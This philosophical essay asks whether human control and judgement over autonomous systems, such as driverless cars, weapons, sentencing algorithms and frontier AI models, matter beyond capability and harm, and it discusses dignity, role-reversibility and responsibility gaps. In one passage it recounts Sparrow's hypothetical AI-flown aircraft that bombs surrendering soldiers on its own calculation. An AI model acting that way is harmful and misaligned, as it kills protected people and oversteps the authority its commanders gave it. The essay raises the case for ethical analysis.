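# Human control as a value in the ethics of autonomous technology

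## Judging machines by capability, by harm and by control

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons and some of the software agents that companies now use for long tasks. When regulators, commanders and engineers decide whether such a machine is acceptable, they mostly consider how well it performs and how much damage it is likely to do. Some ethicists and legal scholars argue that they should also consider whether people keep control of what the machine does, and whether anyone exercises judgement over it. Critics reply that control is valuable only when it makes machines safer, or that the term is too vague to be useful.

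Two car crashes illustrate the disagreement. In one, a man takes a bend too fast and his passenger dies. In the other, the same thing happens with software driving. Each crash kills one person, but newspapers and the public tend to treat the driverless one as more than another road death, and many people feel that it is worse.

That feeling might have nothing to do with control. Driverless cars are new, and new ways of dying get attention. A software fault may also be present in thousands of other cars, so a driverless crash is a warning of future deaths in a way that one driver's mistake is not. To test whether control itself matters, suppose that driverless cars have been around for decades, that they kill people at the same rate as human drivers, and that their faults are no harder to correct than the habits of bad drivers. Is there still a moral difference between the two crashes?

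### What the machine can do

A capability-focused framework is a way of judging a system by what it can do, for example whether it meets a performance standard. Someone who judges the two crashes this way asks whether the man and the software were each competent to drive that road. If both would pass the same test, the crashes are equivalent by this measure.

The usual terms for describing a car's capability come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have both adopted the scheme, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver still does part or all of the driving, which includes watching the road and deciding when to change lanes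 as well as steering and braking. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of it, at least in some conditions. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* gives an older wording of the upper levels, in which the designers of a Level 3 system still expect a human to take over when the system requests it, a Level 4 system has to cope even if the human does not respond, and a Level 5 system can drive in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

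These levels are descriptive. SAE International does not claim that Level 4 is better than Level 2, and a regulator who wants to judge cars by capability has to add a standard, such as a driving test that the system must pass. The levels do include people, and an earlier SAE summary table has columns for who steers, who monitors the surroundings and who takes over when something goes wrong. But the driver appears in that table as a substitute for capabilities the machine does not yet have. When the machine can do a task, the entry changes from the driver to the system, and this counts only as progress on the scale. The scale does not record whether the driver has also lost something.

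Developers of general AI models use capability thresholds differently, to decide when a model needs safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, explains how the company sets its thresholds. OpenAI picks an area of concern, such as cybersecurity, and works out how a model could contribute to severe harm there, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then specifies what a model would have to be able to do for that harm to become a real risk, and tests its models for that ability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

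A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a model named Astra. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The definition may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

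The Critical definition includes the absence of a person as evidence of how powerful the model is, since a model that needs no help can do more damage, faster. Someone who values control for its own sake would see that absence as a loss even if no damage followed. OpenAI does mention human control in the framework, under AI self-improvement, where it worries that models could improve too quickly for existing oversight to keep up. There it treats control as one of the ways to prevent severe harm.

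### What the machine is likely to cause

Someone using a harm-focused framework judges a system by the deaths, injuries and damage expected from using it, compared with the alternative. Deaths caused by a driverless car are not enough on their own to condemn it, because human drivers kill people too. If the two kinds of car kill at the same rate, a harm-focused judge is indifferent between them, and if the software does even slightly better, the judge prefers it.

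The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument of this kind for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that armed robots could come to behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, and that even imperfect robots could then reduce civilian deaths and property damage. Arkin calls a robot autonomous if, once it has its task, it can pick out a target and attack it without further human intervention. He does not mean that it has anything like free will.

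The argument starts from how soldiers behave. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) cites a US Army Medical Command finding that troops who were stressed, angry, anxious or in mourning, or who had handled the dead, were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. A robot has no fear or desire for revenge and no need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin describes a robot aircraft that detects a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It does not fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. Arkin thinks that using such a machine, if engineers can build it, is a humanitarian act, and in IEEE Spectrum he suggests that "there may even exist a moral imperative for its use".

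The army finding is about soldiers and relies on what they were willing to report about themselves. It gives some reason to think that the human standard is low, but no reason to think that a robot can tell a mourner from a fighter. ASIS International reports Arkin's own proviso that someone would first have to program the robots to distinguish civilians and to know when to fire on a tank. His argument is therefore conditional, and he presents it that way. It matters here because, if the condition is met, anyone who judges weapons only by expected harm would have no ground for objecting to the robots, and a person who still objected would have to appeal to something else.

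The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns against framing the ethics of AI entirely in terms of risk. The first reason it gives is that some ethical considerations are not consequentialist, meaning that they do not depend only on how things turn out. For example, breaking a promise can be wrong even when nobody is worse off. It is much less settled whether losing control of a machine can be wrong in a similar way.

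### What control adds

A control-focused framework treats human control and judgement as a moral consideration, alongside capability and harm, when judging a system. Control here means the power of a person or group to make a system follow their aims, and to understand, monitor, correct or stop it. Control comes in degrees. A driver has more of it on a dry road than on ice. It can also be shared, as when one company writes a car's software and another runs the fleet.

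That definition places control alongside capability and harm. Someone who values control can therefore agree that a car which kills fewer people is better in that respect, and that a weapon which cannot recognise a civilian should not be deployed, however closely an officer supervises it. They deny only that capability and harm are all that matters. The control framework normally keeps all the criteria of the other two and adds human control.

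Control can be weighed against capability and harm in several ways. On a modest version, control only breaks ties, so if two systems are equally safe, the one that people control is better. A stronger version gives control a weight of its own, which might justify accepting somewhat more harm. The strictest version makes control a condition of using the machine at all. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) describes critics who hold this last view about life-and-death settings, and he complains that on some readings of what they demand, the condition amounts to a ban on fully autonomous systems. Arkin's robots, if they worked, might be acceptable under the tie-breaking version but would fail under the strictest one.

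The framework's answer about the two crashes is not obvious, because the passenger who died had no control of the car in either case. In one crash, somebody on the scene did have control and could have slowed down, while in the other, the only people with any control were engineers and managers who had never seen that bend. A defender of control therefore has to explain why it should matter that somebody had it when the victim did not. One answer concerns the victim, and what it means for a person to have a machine decide their fate. Another concerns everyone else, and the worry that nobody can fairly answer for the death, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Either argument could succeed without the other.

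AI developers have begun to include control, or something near it, in their lists of values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines for model behaviour around five values, with harm minimisation and human agency listed separately. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by the company's leaders, goes further and gives keeping people in control as a reason to limit how capable AI becomes relative to them. The Critical threshold also limits capability, but the essay has a different justification, which is to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". None of this proves that control is a value in its own right, because a company can list two values separately and still care about one for the sake of the other. A list also does not settle what to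 do when its items conflict.

### Control without judgement

Control and judgement can exist separately, though people often confuse them and treaty language tends to mention them together. Judgement is a person's own weighing of the reasons for and against an act in a particular case, whereas control is the power to start or stop a machine.

Wood gives the example of setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, which then runs the heating and air-conditioning accordingly. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that tracks how warm he himself feels. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and the colleague suffers. In Wood's view, the thermostat was under his control throughout, but he forgot to think about his colleague. In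 the terms used here, he had control but failed to exercise judgement.

The reverse, in which someone has weighed the reasons but has no power over the machine, is just as common. A bus passenger may see that the driver ought to slow down for the children at the kerb but have no way to make him do it.

In Arkin's cemetery case, the robot aircraft holds fire near a crowd of mourners, as a thoughtful soldier would. But no person weighed the reasons for and against firing at that particular tank with those people standing next to it. Programmers did some weighing months earlier, about tanks and civilians in general. People who argue about autonomous weapons disagree about whether that is good enough. Their disagreement is about judgement more than control, because a commander might well have been able to call the aircraft back.

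Official wording can shift from human judgement to human control. The US Department of Defense, as Wood quotes it, wants commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It then lists means that include systems trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and procedures for switching functions on and off. These are means of control that make judgement possible, but an operator could have all of them and still approve every attack without thinking.

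### Control as a means and as an end

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. For example, the emergency stop button on an escalator gives passengers a little control over the machine solely to prevent injuries, so nobody would miss the button if escalators never injured anyone.

Something has non-instrumental value if it is valuable in itself, or as part of something valuable in itself, regardless of what it brings about. Suppose a matchmaker could reliably pick a better husband for a woman than she would pick for herself. Many people think she would still have reason to want to choose, and that this reason has little to do with getting a better husband. Philosophers who defend this kind of value usually connect it with autonomy, dignity, or the virtue of self-control.

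More control is not always better. People usually think control over another adult is bad in itself. Control can also have bad effects. A driverless car that obeyed every spoken order would stop dead on a motorway if a passenger told it to, and could cause a pile-up. Any defensible claim about the value of control has to specify who has it and over what.

How much a control-focused framework adds depends on whether control is valuable in itself or only because it prevents deaths and injuries. If it is valuable only for preventing harm, a complete estimate of expected harm already includes its value, and counting control separately would count it twice. It might still be wise to insist on control in practice, since estimates of harm for new machines are often poor and a person who can intervene provides some protection against error, but this reason weakens as the estimates improve. If control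 is valuable in itself, there is a reason to keep it however good the machine becomes.

The debate sometimes overlooks the possibility that control might be a means to something other than safety, such as having a person who can fairly answer for what happened. Its value would then be instrumental, but counting deaths and injuries would still leave it out. So showing that control is "merely instrumental" does not show that a harm-focused framework is enough.

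### In, on and off the loop

Military writers have shorthand terms for a person's role in a machine's decisions, and other fields have borrowed them. Following Wood, a person is *in the loop* if they take part directly in each decision, *on the loop* if the machine acts without needing their input but they can override it throughout, and *off the loop* if they can neither guide nor override it after launch. An air-defence gun could work in any of these ways. Its computer might propose a target and wait for an officer to fire. It might fire by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it. Or the crew might switch it on and leave, with no link back to it. A gun whose officer approves every shot is not strictly an autonomous system in the sense given at the start.

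The loop terms describe where a person is but leave open what the person can do from there, so reading them as a scale of control, with "in" at the top, is a mistake, or at least a large assumption. An officer in the loop may press the button each time without understanding what the computer has detected or what it tends to get wrong, and Wood grants that this is not control in any sense worth demanding. More contentiously, he argues that people can keep control of an off-the-loop weapon by setting its operating limits and permitted targets in advance. He points out that he would still control his thermostat even if he could change the setting only early in the morning. His opponents think that an attack on human beings needs more control than that.

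The demand for control as a separate requirement grew out of this military debate. Wood traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who in 2013 called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. It means substantial control, more than pressing a button, though its exact meaning is disputed. Writers on medicine and driverless vehicles adopted the phrase, followed by writers on AI in general. There is now a similar worry about public administration, where an official may act on an algorithm's label for a traveller or an applicant without knowing how it was produced. In the United Nations talks on weapons, delegates have moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

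Whether any of these fields should treat control as a value of its own depends on two questions. If two systems are equally capable and equally harmful, is there still a moral reason to prefer the one that people control? And can anyone state what control requires precisely enough for an engineer, an officer or a court to tell whether a particular system meets those requirements?

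## Thought experiments about the person a machine decides on

A judge sentences a woman to four years in prison for burglary. An algorithm gives the same sentence to a second woman whose file is identical. Suppose that the judge and the algorithm would agree in every other case as well, including the ones they get wrong. Does the second woman have any complaint that the first does not? If she does, it must concern something other than harm or capability, because her sentence is no longer than the first woman's and the algorithm is as accurate as the judge.

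In the example, the judge and the algorithm must decide every case the same way. If they only made mistakes equally often, they might make them about different people, and a woman whom the algorithm wrongly jailed could say that the judge would have let her go. Hers would be an ordinary complaint about harm. The example also has to exclude side effects, such as reduced public trust in the courts, and an example about weapons has to exclude more. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) list arms races, escalation and faults that spread at machine speed among the usual objections, and someone could raise any of these without thinking that human control is valuable in itself.

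In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro also separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. On the moral question, he thinks that when a state decides on a person's human rights, "no measure of performance" would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a human being.

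### The argument from respect

Several writers object to machine decisions on behalf of the person whom the machine decides on. They differ in the details, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. People have a standing, often called dignity, that limits how others may treat them.
2. A decision to kill a person, imprison them or refuse them life-saving treatment respects that standing only if whoever decides understands what it means for that person, and weighs it.
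3. A machine cannot understand this, however accurate its decisions are.
4. So when a machine decides such a matter alone, the person does not get the respect that others owe them.
5. That is a moral reason against leaving the decision to a machine, even if a human being would have decided the same way.

Many people accept the first premise. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, explains it by comparing a person with a painting. People may have a duty not to damage a painting, but they owe that duty to whoever values it, whereas they owe the duty not to mistreat a person to that person. Dignity can even forbid an act that would save lives. Haiden's example is a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the armed forces could not shoot down a passenger aircraft seized by terrorists, even if it threatened people on the ground, because the state would be using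 the passengers as a means to protect others. Anyone who agrees with the court already thinks that the number of deaths isn't all that matters. But the ruling concerns what the state may do to the passengers and would apply equally to a human pilot and a robot, so it doesn't support the second premise.

The fourth step is slightly awkward because if a machine can't respect anyone, it presumably can't disrespect anyone either, just as a falling rock can kill a climber without insulting him. The failure of respect must then lie with the people who gave the machine the decision.

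### Asaro and Heyns on killing

Asaro defends the second premise by examining soldiers' legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Whether a villager who has carried boxes for a militia meets all three conditions depends on what was in the boxes, what the militia was about to do and what the villager intended. Asaro thinks only a moral agent can interpret a situation like that. He compares it with a trial, where due process gives people a right to question the rules and how a court applies them, and to appeal to human understanding. He concludes that without human judgement, nobody can guarantee that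 a killing is not arbitrary.

A killing might be "arbitrary" because the method of choosing targets is unreliable, as it would be if soldiers drew lots, or because nobody weighed the reasons for it. In the equal-outcome case the machine is as reliable as the soldier, so only the second objection remains. Much of what Asaro writes about interpretation supports the first objection. It gives reasons to expect that machines will apply the law badly, and those reasons weaken as machines improve.

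Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, put the second complaint more directly. In a 2017 article that Haiden quotes, he wrote that someone must "apply his or her mind" and sign off on the conclusion that force is necessary in the particular case. He was concerned with policing as well as war, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Heyns admitted that some people also fail to grasp the importance of life, but he thought machines were by their nature incapable of grasping it.

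Haiden argues that the machine lacks consciousness but need not lack thought. A robot like Arkin's, with no fear for itself, might take more account of its target's life than an exhausted soldier would. But killing would not feel like anything to the robot, and it would never have to live with what it did. This reading clarifies the third premise but makes the second look more doubtful, because it is not obvious why the target should care whether the decider felt anything.

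Heyns answered that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to its humanity and ask it to spare them. Haiden replies that engineers could build a weapon that stops when people throw down their arms, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who might abuse or torture their prisoners. The reply is fair as far as outcomes go. In the equal-outcome case, pleading works exactly as often with the machine as with the soldier, and the target loses only having someone hear the plea and be moved by it.

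Another answer is that sending a machine expresses contempt. Haiden imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She does the job earnestly, and we can add that her review is word for word what a music lover would have written. Haiden thinks the newspaper has still wronged the pianist. But he points out that the pianist might be delighted if the critic were widely read and good for his career, so what the gesture means depends on the story people tell about it. He concludes that killing by machine does not necessarily violate dignity. That seems right, but the insult can still be real, just as refusing to shake someone's hand is a real insult even though only convention makes it one. If the disrespect in a machine's decision also depends on convention, it could fade as people get used to machines.

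### Judges, doctors and recognition

Work on civilian decisions gives the argument a firmer basis, because judges and doctors already have duties to particular people. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to as persons, whatever they have achieved. Her examples include a defendant facing life in prison and a patient refused coverage for a life-saving treatment. In her view, someone has to bear the moral weight of such a decision. That person must appreciate what it will mean for the defendant or patient, endorse it as their own, and tell the person affected.

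Susienka intends her concern to cover correct decisions as much as mistaken ones, so it is separate from the worry about responsibility gaps. She also considers the reply that AI systems might one day become moral agents who could bear the weight of these decisions themselves. She doubts this, but adds that people might still be wrong to give such agents the duties they owe one another.

She also argues that algorithms judge people by statistics, such as their postcode or their parents' behaviour, when a defendant deserves a judgement about her own case. This argument is less convincing. A judge who expects a burglar to reoffend is also generalising from other burglars, and doctors routinely rely on survival rates. Susienka writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but a patient who learns that an operation succeeds nine times in ten has learned something useful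 about their own prospects. An algorithm might also take in more of the facts than a judge with ten minutes for each file. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that opposes autonomous weapons, similarly complains that algorithms reduce people to data points, but radar operators and benefits clerks often see people that way too.

Susienka's central claim, about someone owning the decision, does not depend on any of this. To test it, we can add a third courtroom, where a human judge gives an identical defendant four years without looking up, while thinking about lunch. Suppose this judge's sentences also match the others in every case. If the woman in front of him has as serious a complaint as the woman sentenced by the algorithm, then both cases lack attention, and so do many other human decisions. Susienka would probably accept that, since she thinks a decision of this kind should not leave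 anyone cold. Asaro similarly writes that a weapons operator who has to approve a stream of targets with no time to think may be "no better than an automaton".

Some people will feel that even the bored judge is better than the algorithm. To defend that feeling, they need a reason that does not depend on what goes on in the decider's mind.

### A judge who could be in the dock

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that judgement should be role-reversible, meaning that the decider should be someone who could stand in the place of the person judged. They describe the attitude this produces as "there but for the grace of god" and connect it with self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who decides a neighbour's fate this year might be on trial next year, with the neighbour on the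 jury. They concede that juries mostly did not come about for this reason, but they think it is among the best reasons for keeping them.

In the first courtroom, the judge lives under the same criminal law as the woman she sentences. The police could arrest the judge tomorrow, rightly or wrongly, and somebody else could then take four years of her life. The algorithm has no years to lose, and nobody can put it on trial. Making it more accurate would not change this, nor would making it conscious if it still could not be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. The bored judge passes this test, since a judge who is bored can still be put on trial.

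Real sentencing software gives defendants more familiar grounds for complaint, namely error and bias. Susienka recounts that COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black people as high-risk more often than white people, and wrongly rated white people as low-risk more often than black people. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms. The woman in the second courtroom cannot object to error or bias, so her complaint depends entirely on whether role-reversibility matters in itself.

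How demanding the requirement is depends on what "could" means. If a bare possibility of changing places is enough, the requirement is easy to meet but seems to give the defendant very little. If the prospect has to be realistic, many human judges fail to meet it. A judge with a large house and a secure salary is very unlikely to face trial for burglary, an adult judge will never again be a child defendant, and a citizen who decides immigration cases is in no danger of deportation. Juries do better because courts draw them from the general population.

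Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more generally that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. Restraint is plausibly one such end, since people who may one day suffer a punishment have a motive not to make it cruel. But if an algorithm gives the same sentences as a human judge, those sentences are just as restrained. Self-rule might also survive, at least in part, if the legislators who set the algorithm's sentencing rules had to live under them.

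In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call role-reversibility a "deontic reason", a reason of duty that holds even if machines become better than people by every measure of results. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

The equal-outcome case is a hard test for the claim about mercy, because the algorithm gives as many lighter sentences to people who deserve some leniency as the judge does. Mercy would have to involve something more, perhaps that a person entitled to insist on the full punishment chose not to. That idea makes sense, since a friend who cancels a debt has forgiven the debtor and a computer fault that deletes it has not, even though the debtor ends up with the same money. It is less clear that the defendant is wronged if no mercy is available,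 because nobody can usually demand mercy. She might have a right to a decider who is capable of it, but that needs a separate argument.

### Shells and landmines

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) names the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among the critics of the dignity argument. Birnbacher and others object that artillery shells and landmines, which do not understand the value of the lives they end, show their victims no more respect than a robot would. If death by shellfire does not violate a soldier's dignity, why should death by robot? Haiden notes a related point from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that most deaths at human hands in war may be just as undignified.

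Defenders of the argument reply that they object to how someone or something decides to kill, not to the weapon itself. In a passage Haiden quotes from *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) locate the problem in "the moral character of the targeting process". Asaro proposes a treaty on the same basis. Earlier treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, whereas his would prohibit giving an automated process the authority to start using lethal force, whatever the weapon.

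This is a good reply when an officer has chosen the shell's target, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own target.

The argument from respect works less well for a barrage. An officer who shells a wood because he believes enemy troops are hiding there knows nothing about them as individuals. If respect requires someone to consider each person, he has failed to show it, and so have most bomber crews. If considering the attack as a whole is enough, then a commander who thinks carefully about who is likely to be in the wood, and then sends in an autonomous weapon with strict limits on what it may attack, has shown as much respect as the officer. A defender of the argument must therefore either condemn much ordinary warfare or permit some autonomous weapons. Asaro leans towards the stricter standard. He wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and he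 says the standard should not be lowered just because armies can easily degrade human decisions.

Landmines are different because the victim sets them off, and nobody decides at the moment of the explosion. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, so he can consistently say that they are disrespectful in the same way. But mines also kill farmers and children years after a war has ended, which is another obvious explanation for the horror many people feel at them. An equal-outcome version would be a mine that only enemy soldiers could set off and that disarmed itself when the fighting stopped. Many people would probably say that such a mine is no worse than a rifle, or not much worse, and they would then struggle to explain why an equally discriminating robot is worse. They might answer that the robot classifies people and the mine does not, but it would be odd if killing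 someone with a weapon that takes no account of who they are were more respectful than using one that does.

So the reply defeats the simplest version of the objection but does not show that autonomous weapons are a special case among the many impersonal ways of killing in war. The objection does much less damage to the argument about courts and hospitals, because defendants and patients can already expect a person to consider their case individually and would lose that if a machine decided instead.

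### What the person would choose

Someone whose life or liberty is at stake might prefer whichever decider is less likely to make a mistake. That preference bears on whether a machine's decision would disrespect them, which is a separate question from how to weigh accuracy against human control. Susienka accepts that someone who has repeatedly faced bias in the courts may want an AI judge, and she does not think others should necessarily stop them. On that view, people have a moral right to a human decision that they can give up. If the woman in the second courtroom freely chose the algorithm, it's hard to see how using it demeans her.

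The account of dignity that Haiden borrows from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel supports the same conclusion. Kriegel connects dignity with the idea that people have privileged access to their own minds, so others should not presume to correct them about what they think and feel. Haiden infers that it is up to people to decide what they appreciate. It would be strange to base dignity on that idea and then tell the woman she is wrong to be content with the algorithm.

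A villager in a war zone who knew that one army used soldiers and the other used robots that made half as many mistakes about civilians would very probably hope for the robots, though people in her position rarely get to choose. Her preference would not prove that the disrespect is imaginary, since people accept indignities for the sake of safety, as when they let a stranger search them at an airport. But it does make Asaro's absolute position, that no level of performance could justify the robots, harder to defend as something that armies owe to her. Anyone who defends it that way has to explain why her preference for staying alive counts for so little.

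### What equal outcomes can establish

If the woman in the second courtroom has a complaint, there is at least one moral reason that capability and harm leave out. But the example gives almost no information about how strong that reason is, because even a trivial reason is decisive when everything else is equal. Since the two sentences are identical, the example doesn't show whether the woman should accept an extra month in prison in exchange for a human judge, or whether a state should accept one more wrongful conviction in every thousand to keep human judges.

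It is also unclear whether the intuition should be trusted. Kahn (2022), who sees much merit in Asaro's position, observes that it starts from intuitive premises. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars whom Asaro criticises, had complained that this kind of objection "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which assumes throughout that combatants are human. But the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions had no other kind of combatant to consider, so their assumption is weak evidence of what they would have said about robots.

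A 2015 report by the UN's disarmament research institute, which Haiden quotes, identified an "instinctual revulsion" at the idea of machines deciding to kill, and suggested that people might be reacting to a violation of dignity. They might equally be reacting to something unfamiliar, or they might not fully believe the example. Anyone who has used a computer will find it hard to imagine software that never does worse than a good judge, and may keep worrying about errors the example rules out.

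One partial check is to replace the machine with a person. Suppose that a court hires a judge from abroad who sentences by video link, will never enter the country and can never come under its laws. Her sentences match the local judge's in every case. Someone who objects to her cannot be reacting to the strangeness of robots, and the objection may give role-reversibility some independent support. If someone objects only to the algorithm, the objection needs a different explanation, and the case of the bored judge helps test whether attention is that explanation.

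## Thought experiments about the people who hand over a decision

When the algorithm took over sentencing in the second courtroom, the judge it replaced and the citizens in whose name she passed sentence may also have lost something. Philosophers have given four main reasons for people in their position to keep a decision: somebody should be able to answer for it, only a person can make it for the right reasons, losing control of one's own machines is a failure of self-control, and citizens who give up enough decisions no longer govern themselves. Each reason is meant to hold even if the machine decides as well as a person would.

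### A war crime with nobody to try

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and plainly want to surrender. The aircraft identified the soldiers correctly and received its orders without error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

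Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself could be responsible, and rejects all three. By an autonomous agent he means one whose actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, which is a much stronger sense of "autonomous" than Arkin's. He argues that to the extent that an action is the agent's own, nobody else can be responsible for it, so the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less responsible the programmers and the officer are. But he also finds it hard to see how anyone could hold the aircraft responsible. He accepts that a missile that only finds its own way to a target raises no new problem.

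In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the complaint becomes that there is nobody to punish. Andreas Matthias had already described a responsibility gap for machines that learn in 2004. Makers and operators cannot predict what such a machine will do once it has learned from experience, so Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.

Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He calls this the least that soldiers owe their enemies, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He also thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that armies would fight worse wars if there were nobody to prosecute. The last reason is about harm, but the others would hold even if robots killed no more prisoners than human pilots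 do. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in any war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

One possible solution is to have a person approve every attack. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, the manager quickly insisted that people would do so. Sparrow expects this to work only for a while, because battles are getting faster and the military pressures that make autonomous weapons attractive will also push armies to remove humans, who are slower, from the decision.

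### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019) doubts that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people who see one falsely assume that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. On one understanding of control, a person controls an outcome if it follows their decision across a fair range of circumstances. The officer in Sparrow's example decides whether to launch the aircraft, and if she keeps it on the ground, it does not bomb the prisoners. Himmelreich is working towards the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

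But an officer can control whether something happens without having any reason to expect it. According to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the gap opens when a robot does something that the officer could not foresee, or that went beyond her control or authorisation, so that it would be unfair to blame her. Suppose the aircraft has flown a thousand missions and never attacked anyone who was surrendering. If it bombs the prisoners on its next mission, the officer who launched it is hardly a murderer. If another officer launches the same model a week later and it does the same thing, he deserves serious blame. Such gaps should therefore be widest with new machines and shrink as people learn what they do, although a software update might open them again.

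Even the second officer only took a reckless risk with the prisoners' lives, whereas the human pilot would have killed them on purpose. A court could convict the officer, but perhaps not of anything as grave as the massacre. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that people who let lethal robots loose are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do. The disagreement is about whether responsibility in that sense is strong enough to match the crime.

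An army could also have an officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the aircraft does, as a captain does for a ship. Sparrow's wording seems to allow this, since he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for each decision to kill. But he also wants the responsibility to be just, and an officer who accepts it for a machine that nobody can predict may only be volunteering as a scapegoat. Some writers propose that meaningful human control must meet a tracing condition, which guards against this by requiring that the responsible person also understand the system.

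Another reply is that responsibility for human decisions is no easier to assign. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, points out that fear, faulty memory and lack of time have always made soldiers' decisions hard to reconstruct. A machine can record the information it used and the options it rejected, and investigators can use that record as evidence against a commander. Such a record would be useful after the many real attacks in which nobody can establish why a missile hit a particular house. It would not help with Sparrow's example, where everyone already knows what the aircraft did and why. DKI APCSS considers unpredictable behaviour the more serious ethical problem. That is plausible, but someone who judged weapons only by expected harm would also want them to be predictable.

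The legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a worry that would remain even if there were no gap. A human judge takes direct responsibility for a particular sentence. The people who design and install an AI judge are also responsible, but in a way he calls "distal and diffuse". Even if a justice minister announced that she took responsibility for every sentence the algorithm passed, the woman in the second courtroom might still feel, with some reason, that nobody had taken responsibility for hers. Tasioulas thinks this matters whether or not the sentences are correct, though he leaves open how much.

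### Gaps that people might want

John Danaher, another philosopher of law and technology, has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses has to live with having done so. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was easier than it was, by bearing the guilt, or by passing the decision and its guilt to someone else. Passing the decision to a machine spares everyone the guilt, because a machine has no conscience.

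Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. The patients are the same age and equally ill, and each has small children. If an algorithm allocates the ventilator, one patient still dies, but no doctor has to remember choosing which. It seems harsh to make a doctor live with that memory so that someone can be held responsible.

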